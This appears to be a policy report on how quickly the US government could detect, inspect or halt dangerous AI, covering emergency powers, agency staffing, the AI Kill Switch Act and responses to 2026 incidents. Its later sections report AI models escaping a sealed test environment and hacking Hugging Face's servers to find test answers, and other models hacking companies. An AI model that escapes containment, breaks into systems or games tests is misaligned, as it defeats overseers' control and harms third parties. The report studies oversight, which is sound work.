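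Agencies with overlapping jobs cause further delay. GAO has reported on such overlaps every year since 2011. In food safety, for example, it counts 15 agencies administering at least 30 laws. One department inspects frozen cheese pizza, and another inspects the pizza if it has pepperoni. This mostly wastes money in ordinary times, but in an emergency, several agencies may each have to agree before anyone can act, or each may assume another is handling the problem. An emergency order doesn't fix this unless it names an office that can overrule the others.

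### What emergency powers reach

The fastest tool the government has used against an AI company so far is the export-control letter. The Commerce Department can notify a single company that it now needs a licence to share a particular product with foreigners. The letter takes effect when it arrives. The 2018 export-control law exempts such orders from public comment and most ordinary court review.

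The June 2026 letter about Claude Fable 5 barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, both inside the United States and abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter could cover foreign nationals inside the country because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it.

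A training run in an American data centre doesn't export anything as long as only Americans can access the results, so it isn't clear that a letter could stop one. A letter could still badly disrupt a project, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign, and a company that had to shut them out might have to pause. But in the most dangerous scenario, in which AI does most of the research, the company would depend less on these researchers, so the letter would slow it down less.

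The 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual basis for economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, but can declare it and sign an order on the same day. The government can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It could stop an AI developer from selling to foreign customers, taking foreign investment or renting computers to foreign companies. In 2023 President Biden used IEEPA to start work on a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who use their machines to train large models.

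IEEPA fits a domestic training run badly because it covers threats from abroad. If an American company trains a model on its own computers and the danger is that the model will escape human control, the threat is domestic. Government lawyers could point to the company's foreign investors, or argue that foreign spies might steal the model, but these arguments are untested. The Act also doesn't let the president restrict "informational materials". A federal judge relied on this exception in September 2020 to block a ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok, hours before it was due to begin. A company could argue that model weights are informational materials too.

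The Defense Production Act is the only one of these laws that clearly applies to purely domestic business. It might allow the government to slow a training run by steering chips elsewhere or making a company do other work first. The government can also move quickly under the Act, since Commerce's regulations allow it to require a company to answer an emergency order within six hours. However, nobody knows whether courts would accept using the Act to prevent something from being made.

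The Act's power to demand information, which President Biden used for his reporting order, also covers inspections. To administer or enforce the Act, the president may take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "premises or property". This is a better legal basis for finding out what a company is training than anything in the other two laws. But officials must define the purpose of an inspection beforehand and make sure that no agency already has the information.

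### What courts have allowed

During the Korean War, steelworkers threatened to strike, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On 8 April 1952 he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. He didn't rely on a particular law. The Defense Production Act contained a procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers said it was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. A federal judge ruled against the seizure 21 days after Truman's order, and the Supreme Court agreed on 2 June, by six votes to three.

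Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the standard framework for such cases. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it, with an uncertain zone in between. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize factories to settle strikes, so Truman's power was at its weakest. A president who ordered a halt to AI training without relying on a law would probably be in the uncertain zone, since Congress has neither allowed nor forbidden it.

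An emergency order that courts eventually strike down can still be in force for most of a fast takeoff. In the steel case, an appeals court put the first judge's ruling against the seizure on hold, so the government kept the mills for 55 days before it lost. President Trump imposed worldwide tariffs under IEEPA in April 2025, and importers paid them for about ten months before the Supreme Court ruled that the Act didn't authorise them. But a judge can also suspend an order before it takes effect, as happened with TikTok, so the government can't count on having this time.

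The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic gives some idea of how judges treat this kind of pressure on an AI developer. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

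The San Francisco judge suspended the designation in March, about a month after the Pentagon announced it. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the company's separate challenge. Both rulings were interim, so neither settled whether the Pentagon could keep either designation permanently.

The designation threatened Anthropic's business but did not stop the company from training models. It may also make later safety orders harder to defend. The Brennan Center notes that Commerce's letter about Fable 5 raised questions about whether the feud had played a part, though allies of the administration denied that it had. If a company can show that officials were already trying to punish it, a judge has more reason to doubt that a sudden order is really about safety.

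### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could remove some of this uncertainty. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which has not become law. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down if they pose significant risks. Lieu also wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models.

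A requirement to keep a working off switch would mainly shorten execution, because a company that had built and tested one in advance wouldn't have to work out during a crisis which computers to turn off. Clear authority would shorten the legal step, because the president would be acting with the backing of Congress, which is when Jackson thought presidential power was greatest. Neither would help officials find out that a model was dangerous. A switch that shuts down a finished system also might not stop a training run, so the requirement's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined the systems it covered.

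### How long would it take to send in 50 inspectors?

Suppose the government wants 50 qualified inspectors working inside frontier AI developers, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants. The timeline for the ordinary route begins once Congress has passed a law allowing this and provided the money, so it excludes the time spent on the law itself. The timeline for the emergency route begins when the president decides to use the inspection clause of the Defense Production Act, assuming the Act is in force and an agency has money it can use.

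The table adds up the days. Asterisks mark assumptions, and the other figures come from the sources above.

| Step | Ordinary route | Emergency route | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the legal right to enter | 521 | 7* | Yes |
| Hire 50 people | 101 | 21* | Yes |
| Vet them | 148 | 24 | Only after hiring, but alongside the other steps |
| Provide secure computers | 180* | 30* | Yes |
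| Total, one step after another | 950 | 82 | |
| Total, with steps in parallel | 521 | 45 | |

The 521 days consist of 60 for White House review of the proposed rule, 401 from the first notice to the final rule, and 60 for the waiting period. Hiring and vetting together take 249 days, or 344 with the 243-day clearance figure for contractors, so the inspectors would be ready long before they had the right to go in. Faster hiring and clearances would therefore not bring the ordinary date forward. Congress could bring it forward by writing the inspectors' rights into the law, so that the agency didn't need a rule first. The inspectors could then start on day 249, once they were hired and vetted.

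On the emergency route, staffing limits the agency's speed from the start. The 45-day figure is also based on the company letting the inspectors in. If the company persuaded a judge to suspend the order, the inspectors would have to wait, even if the agency had hired them quickly.

Finding 50 qualified people would be difficult even without time pressure. Most work for the companies they would inspect or for competitors, and many own shares they would have to sell unless an agency gave them a waiver. O'Brien and colleagues describe several ways to hire outsiders without the usual competition, each with restrictions. Universities and nonprofits can lend staff to the government, but this typically takes three to six months, and for-profit companies aren't eligible. Agencies can also appoint experts from anywhere, but those experts can't do the work of regular employees, and their pay is capped.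 The cap was about $163,000 a year in 2025.

Many of these conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to contractors, and some contractors already have clearances. They could run tests and advise officials. But only a government employee may exercise the government's judgement, so a contractor couldn't decide that a company had failed an inspection.

The quickest option in the study is a temporary appointment for a "critical hiring need". It lasts 30 days and an agency can extend it once, for another 30, but the same person can't work under it for more than 60 days in a year. Inspectors who started on day 45 would have to leave by day 105, and their permanent replacements wouldn't be ready until day 249, even if the agency began recruiting them on the first day. To cover the gap, the agency would need three more groups of 50. It could instead appoint the inspectors as experts, who can stay longer,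 and argue that they weren't doing the work of regular employees because the agency had no AI inspectors yet. Its own lawyers would have to accept that argument before anyone could start.

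## How well does the government carry out its own AI policies?

Both timelines for the 50 inspectors assume that agencies do what Congress or the president tells them to. Researchers at Stanford University have been checking since 2022 whether agencies carry out AI policy. At first, the researchers could confirm little of the required work. Agencies later became much better at meeting deadlines, but most of what they finished on time was plans, reports and appointments, which don't by themselves give the government any control over a dangerous model.

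### The first AI mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined three measures from President Trump's first term: a 2019 order promoting American leadership in AI, a December 2020 order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month. The researchers split these into 45 requirements, such as publishing a report by a certain date. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met each requirement, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

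Public evidence confirmed that agencies had met about 27 percent of the requirements and had failed to meet 16 percent on time. It didn't settle the other 58 percent, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 27 to about 84 percent. Some duties, such as taking part in interagency groups, leave little public trace even when officials carry them out.

Agencies met none of the four deadlines in the AI in Government Act, including one for creating a job category for AI specialists. The White House budget office published the guidance on regulating AI that the 2019 order required, but about 16 months late.

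That guidance told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans listing their legal authority over AI. Lawrence and colleagues found plans from only 5 of the 41 agencies they thought it covered. The Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security had published no plan. The health department identified 11 relevant laws in its plan, but the Energy Department wrote "None" in every section. In an emergency, officials would need to know quickly which agency has the power to act, and good plans would have told them in advance.

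The December 2020 order also required agencies to list their own uses of AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI, 23 had published no list. Homeland Security published one but left out a facial recognition system that its border agency describes on a public website.

Lawrence and colleagues think agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and that unclear instructions made things worse. The orders didn't specify exactly which agencies they covered. For one order, a committee was responsible for deciding this, but when the researchers asked one of its members, they got no answer. Agencies may also have seen little point in hurrying to carry out the second order, since Trump signed it after losing the 2020 election. The researchers found few comparable counts for other policy areas, so their study doesn't show that the government is worse at carrying out AI policy than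 other policies.

After the findings came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies published a list of AI uses or an explanation. Some of their failures were therefore quick to fix once someone was checking.

### What Executive Order 14110 achieved

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was much clearer than the earlier orders about who had to do what, and by when. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) claimed that agencies had completed on schedule all of the more than 100 actions due by then.

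Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) divided the order into 150 requirements and looked for independent evidence that the ones the White House claimed were complete had been completed. The table combines HAI's results, from *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, with those of the earlier study and a GAO audit. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit.

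| What the researchers checked | Who checked | Requirements | Verified as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2019 and 2020 mandates, in late 2022 | Lawrence and colleagues | 45 | About 27% |
| Order 14110, after 90 days | Stanford HAI | 21 | 52% |
| Order 14110, after 180 days | Stanford HAI | 69 | 71% |
| Order 14110, selected items due in March 2024 | GAO | 13 | 100% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The first row includes duties without a deadline, while Stanford HAI's two rows for Biden's order include only items that were due and that the White House said were complete. The figures also understate the early progress on Biden's order. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) reports that 8 of the 21 items due in the first 90 days were in progress, and that there were only two for which it found no conclusive evidence. Agencies also had good reason to keep some of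 the work secret, such as their assessments of how AI could endanger power grids and other critical infrastructure.

Wang and colleagues examine a mandate more comparable to the earlier ones. Biden's budget office told agencies to publish plans for managing their own use of AI, and 30 of the 35 largest agencies either did so or declared that they used no AI. Most of the largest departments met the deadline, and the rest published within weeks. With clear instructions and attention from the White House, agencies therefore responded far better than they had a few years earlier.

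The plans often lacked detail, though. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI for their staff, but only 9 explained how they were putting safeguards into practice. Agencies also had to appoint a chief AI officer, and 89 percent of the officers they named publicly already had another major job. About two-thirds of agencies didn't specifically request money for AI work in their 2025 budgets. Outside the Defense Department, those that did asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, enough for one or two experts.

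Most of Biden's order concerned how the government itself should study, buy and use AI. Cameron Kerry suggests in Brookings' *How has the White House AI executive order delivered on its promises* that the order's most consequential product may have been the budget office's guidance to agencies. For frontier developers, the most important part was the duty to report to Commerce under the Defense Production Act, which gave officials information they could have used to detect danger earlier.

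But Commerce didn't propose a rule requiring quarterly reports until September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order. Finalizing the rule at the median pace of 401 days would have taken until October 2025. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

Many people had expected the order's work to outlast Biden's presidency. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) predicted that agencies would have carried out most of the order before a new president could repeal it. This was largely correct for the reports and guidance, which agencies had already finished, but wrong for mandatory reporting by companies, which needs a continuing legal basis.

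### Trump's second term

The new administration kept some of the old requirements and added others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 requirements in force in July 2025 that applied to or affected the whole government, and ten groups that helped oversee or advise on the work. GAO did not check whether agencies had met the requirements.

GAO's follow-up on its earlier audit is more informative. In December 2023, GAO gave 19 agencies 35 recommendations for meeting AI requirements that already applied to them. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations, and the other 16 had carried out none. Much of the recommended work was paperwork, such as completing lists of AI uses. Agencies might reasonably put that off during a crisis, but there was no crisis for most of the 19 months they had.

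GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials had trouble finding technical experts to judge companies' proposals for AI systems. The agencies GAO interviewed also didn't regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI, so an office making its first purchase may repeat mistakes another office has already made.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains 103 recommendations, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump’s Ambitious AI Action Plan* found that many of the plan's provisions had no clear timeline, no designated agency and no source of funding. Without these, it's hard to tell whether a provision is behind schedule or which agency is responsible.

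Agencies have still done a fair amount. The Wilson Center lists model evaluations, new standards, grants and requests for information, and GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* reports that several recommendations have become working programmes. A simple count of the recommendations agencies have acted on would treat these alike, although a request for information may lead to nothing. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report, the British government claims to have met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions after a year. This is also a self-assessment, but Britain publishes a dashboard of progress on each action, which makes it easier to check.

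Two officials left the White House science office soon after the administration published its AI plan. FedScoop's *Lynne Parker exits White House following publication of AI plan* reports that Parker, the office's second most senior official, considered her mission complete. Dean Ball, a policy adviser there, thought he wasn't the best person to drive the plan's implementation. Neither left in protest, but the office lost experience just as agencies were starting to carry out the plan.

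*One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the White House's approach to AI security had moved away from the AI Action Plan. The change may have been sensible, since AI systems had become much better at hacking during that year, but agencies that had spent the year following the plan had to adjust to new priorities.

### How fast can officials fix a rule that isn't working?

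The export controls on AI chips are a good test of how well the government carries out its AI policies, because the affected companies could redesign their products. On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and how fast it exchanged data with other chips.

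Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, got around the rule by cutting the data speed of its A100 chip from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second while leaving its computing power unchanged. It announced the modified chip, offered to Chinese customers as the A800, about a month after the rule came out. In 2023 it did much the same with its newer H100 chip, creating the H800.

Commerce closed this gap on 17 October 2023, just over a year after the first rule. It dropped the limit on data speed and set new limits based on a chip's total computing power and on its computing power relative to its size. Companies were supposed to get 30 days to adjust, but within a week the government told Nvidia to comply immediately. The government took a year to notice the problem and agree on a fix, but only days to put the fix into effect. Commerce issued both rules without first asking for public comment, so the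 comment process didn't cause the delay.

The year mattered because chips bought before a rule changes keep working afterward. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to comply with the new limits. Commerce required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and three months later the administration agreed to let sales resume. That reversal was a policy choice rather than a failure of execution. Some of the delay in 2023 may also have been deliberate, since officials were trying to limit the damage to American chip companies.

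A rule on AI models could have the same weakness. Biden's reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. A company could have avoided it by staying just below that threshold or by finding a training method that needed fewer calculations. In a slow takeoff, officials would have time to notice this and change the threshold. If they again needed a year, a fast takeoff would be over before the new threshold took effect.

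### Who would do the work now?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would probably be the first federal office to notice a problem with an AI model. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Most of the companies whose models it tests are American.

The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the White House made its new director resign within days of his arrival. He had worked at Anthropic, and some officials thought the administration's feud with the company was the reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, has also been the centre's acting director since then.

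In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out that month's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

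The White House has since become more directly involved with the centre. In October it was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

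This could help the government respond faster. A tester who finds something alarming might reach the president's advisers in hours, without first convincing several layers of Commerce officials. It could also bring the centre more money. But critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. And if the centre publishes nothing, Congress and outside researchers can't tell when the White House is ignoring a danger that the centre has found.

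More money and better access would not solve every problem with testing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely they act. Earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so an agent could pass despite making a serious mistake along the way.

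Other agencies have also lost people. CISA lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, in 2025. The administration has still given it new AI work, including helping to design the June order's testing scheme.

In December 2025 the administration launched the Tech Force, a programme that aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists into government. By June 2026 it had hired 10. Pay is one obstacle. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scale at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what even a typical AI specialist earns in industry. The institute is an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, so complaints about the government's lack of AI staff don't come only from the president's opponents.

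Guidance on AI emergencies is also taking a long time. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents that drew more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and it published its report in November. According to ExecutiveGov, participants identified several problems. Ordinary security software may not detect an AI agent's unauthorized actions. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use many other services, and investigators may struggle to reproduce what happened because the same AI system can behave differently each time.

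These findings are useful to anyone who might have to shut down a dangerous system, but the report mostly sets out future work, such as updating NIST's general guide to handling security incidents and forming a group on how to monitor and contain agents. OpenAI disclosed its models' escape in July, after the workshop but before the report, so officials had to deal with that case without the new guidance.

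### Can small expert teams make up for this?

Some people think these figures make the government look weaker than it is, because responding to an AI emergency might take only a few dozen good people with access to the right models. The testing centre's history gives this view some support, since it has worked faster than most federal offices. The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023, and within a year the centre had signed agreements with two leading developers and started testing their models before release. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, including one released less than six weeks earlier.

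Existing expertise seems to help in other cases too. GAO's 2023 audit found that Commerce and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, had fully met the AI requirements GAO chose to check. Commerce had to plan technical standards for AI, and its standards agency, NIST, had been doing that for other technologies for decades.

A small team can also be fragile. The CDC laboratory that developed the first coronavirus test was a small expert unit, and it couldn't get enough staff when it needed them. The AI testing centre lost two directors in a few months, and a few officials were able to stop its public work. The centre also depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. A team like this can speed up detection, but it can't order a company to stop, and it would need other agencies' help to check that a company had obeyed such an order.

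The centre survived the change of president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and directed it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It kept its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Trump administration also kept the requirement for chief AI officers, and several Biden-era appointees stayed in the job. FedScoop's *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump* reports that the government no longer publishes a full list of these officers. FedScoop could identify only 17 of about two dozen on the main council, and two departments refused to name theirs.

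So a new president doesn't necessarily destroy the government's technical knowledge. But the work that survived in 2025 placed few demands on AI companies, which could choose whether to let the centre test their models. Reporting had been compulsory, but that requirement ended with Biden's order.

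## How fast did Washington react to the AI events of 2026?

By 2026 the federal government could request a lot from AI companies but had little power to compel them. Three events then tested it in less than four months. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company let only selected organisations use it. In June, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share AI models.

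Officials responded to each of the three events within three days. But only the June releases led to a measure that a developer legally had to obey, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. The other two events led to a voluntary testing scheme, a voluntary accord, voluntary guidelines and two task forces.

The day counts below start when each event became public. If officials knew earlier, they took longer than these figures suggest.

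### 56 days to an executive order

| Date | Step | Days since announcement | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, and officials warn the banks | 0 | |
| By 17 April | Senior officials meet Anthropic's chief executive | 10 | 10 |
| 5 May | Commerce's testing centre announces agreements with three more developers | 28 | 18 |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order | 56 | 28 |
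| 28 July | Officials preview the testing framework to companies | 112 | 56 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the framework | 116 | 4 |
| 4 August | White House discusses a finished framework with companies | 119 | 3 |

Officials saw the danger immediately. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury and urged them to protect their systems against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). By luck, many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. A warning was also the easiest response, since it needs no legal authority or new staff.

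Within ten days, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The government wanted to use the model as well as guard against it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Treasury and other agencies were interested in access, and both sides tried to keep the talks separate from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

On 5 May, Commerce's testing centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk reports that the centre had already renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities. It could therefore add companies to an existing arrangement without waiting for the president. The centre may have begun negotiating before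 April, though, so Mythos wasn't necessarily the reason for the new agreements.

The executive order took longer, partly because the White House had to reverse its own policy. Trump had revoked Biden's order and threatened to sue states that enforced their own AI rules. The Week's *AI* quotes a journalist who said the administration had "pulled a 180" on AI oversight. The cancelled signing in May delayed the order by about a month at most, so the technology executives' objections explain only part of the 56 days.

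### What the order requires

Every deadline in the June order applies to a federal agency. By 2 July, CISA had to issue binding instructions for defending civilian government networks. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would find software flaws and distribute fixes. By 1 August, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to create a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking, set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and design the voluntary testing framework. Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

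The order requires nothing of the companies. Developers can choose whether to ask if a model is covered, whether to give the government access to it, and whether to let officials help select the partners who get it early. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order contains no penalties for staying out, though a company that does might find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Some news reports made the order sound stricter than it was. For example, Martin (2026) describes it in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* as requiring federal vetting before public release.

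The agencies seem to have met the 60-day deadline or missed it by only a few days. They previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 28 July, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the White House met AI companies a week later to discuss a finished version.

But the administration did not publish the framework. On 6 August it still hadn't released details of how the tests would work, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's tech ties blamed for AI inaction by MAGA Republicans, Democrats* (2026), although Reuters had reported that they would cover only a few models. Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense, because a company that knew the threshold could aim to score just below it. It's harder to see why the rest of the framework had to be secret, since developers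 who weren't at the meetings would need to know how to take part.

Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the framework would cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Press reports said it would exempt them, but The Daily Signal reported that officials were considering including them. Their coverage matters a lot because developers can't withdraw open models if a problem turns up after release.

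So the 116 days cover only the time the agencies had to design the framework, not the time the government took to get a working one. By early August, officials had not released enough information for anyone outside the government and the companies to judge whether the framework worked.

A scheme for testing models before release has to be ready before the next important release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, one week after Trump signed the order and 53 days before the framework was due. If agencies needed 60 days to design the framework, Trump would have had to sign the order by 10 April, three days after the Mythos Preview announcement, for the framework to be ready by 9 June. Even that would have left no time for the 30 days of testing. The framework would therefore have been too late even if the May signing had not been cancelled.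 To test Fable 5 before its release, officials would have had to rely on the testing centre's existing agreement with Anthropic.

### Three days to a shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations. Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the export-control letter barring foreign nationals from both models because of a concern about their safeguards. Anthropic cut off all its customers the same day to make sure it complied.

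The government sent the letter three days after the release, and the company complied in less than a day. No other response in 2026 was nearly as fast. Commerce already had the power it needed, so it didn't have to wait for a new law or rule. It also had to deal with only one company, which could switch off the models on its own.

Anthropic complied but argued that the government's findings didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier releases. Anthropic had a financial interest in saying this, since it was preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

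Commerce began easing the restrictions in the last full week of June, when it let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The threat was credible because he had just restricted the models once.

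That month, officials also asked OpenAI, without sending a letter, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delay the full public launch. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process was not "optimal". After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI may have thought that refusing would lead to a formal order. If so, the binding measure against Anthropic made later voluntary requests more effective.

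### The letter came before the testing process

Commerce sent the letter ten days after Trump signed the June order and 50 days before the testing framework was due, so it restricted two models before the government had finished the process for deciding which models were dangerous enough to need special attention.

Under the new process, officials could examine a model before the company gave it to outside partners, so the company could fix any problems they found before anyone depended on the model. In June, officials stepped in after Fable 5's release, so customers who had started using it lost access without warning. The letter also couldn't undo anything people had done with the model in the three days it was available.

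The order also affected far more people than the letter named, because Anthropic shut out Americans as well. The New York Times called it "unusually expansive", noting that it could stop Anthropic's employees in allied countries such as Britain and Canada from using the models. Some European politicians described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

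A more charitable view is that the government acted on the information it had, narrowed the restriction once it knew more, and ended it within three weeks. A government that can reverse a measure quickly can justify imposing it on weaker evidence, which could be very useful in a fast takeoff. But companies would need a process predictable enough to plan around, which they clearly didn't have in June.

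### 70 days to a voluntary accord

OpenAI's models carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis described in The Daily Signal. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, writes that two models broke out of a sealed testing environment on their own and got into Hugging Face's servers while looking for the answers to a security test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more powerful, unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, 12 days after the hacking began.

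The table counts from OpenAI's disclosure. The last three rows are deadlines.

| Date | Step | Days since disclosure | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role | 0 | |
| 23 July | White House says it is monitoring the situation | 2 | 2 |
| 29 July | Trump says he is looking at controls | 8 | 6 |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the accord | 70 | 62 |
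| 4 October | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 75 | 5 |
| 15 October | The force meets and adopts its charter | 86 | 11 |
| 16 October | Three agencies publish incident practices | 87 | 1 |
| 5 November | Justice Department announces its own task force | 107 | 20 |
| 3 December | Officials and companies set the accord's first deadlines | 135 | 28 |
| 31 December | Companies should have external auditors | 163 | 28 |
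| 31 January 2027 | Companies should have minimum internal standards | 194 | 31 |
| 12 February 2027 | The force's 120 days end | 206 | 12 |

The White House first commented on the rogue OpenAI agent two days after OpenAI did, according to CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*. An official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, knew about the incident and was monitoring it. On 29 July, Trump said, "We're looking at controls" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). He added that he didn't want to restrict American companies so much that China overtook them.

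By far the longest gap in the table was the 62 days between the president saying that he was considering controls and the government agreeing on anything. Officials already knew that AI models had broken into a real company. During those 62 days, Anthropic also disclosed that some of its own models had hacked into three companies' systems. It is therefore hard to attribute the accord to the Hugging Face breach alone, so the 70 days measure how long Washington took to respond to a run of incidents that began with that breach.

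### What the companies promised

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let Commerce's centre test its models, did not sign.

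The accord describes four layers of control, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't get into other people's systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should check them again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure any problems get fixed.

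These layers fit the July breach quite well, because the accord covers training as well as finished products, and the breach happened during a test, before any customer used the more powerful of the two models. The June order, by contrast, mostly concerns the period shortly before a release.

But the accord doesn't name an auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies are supposed to work out common standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company can choose its own auditor, so a company that wanted an easy audit could probably get one.

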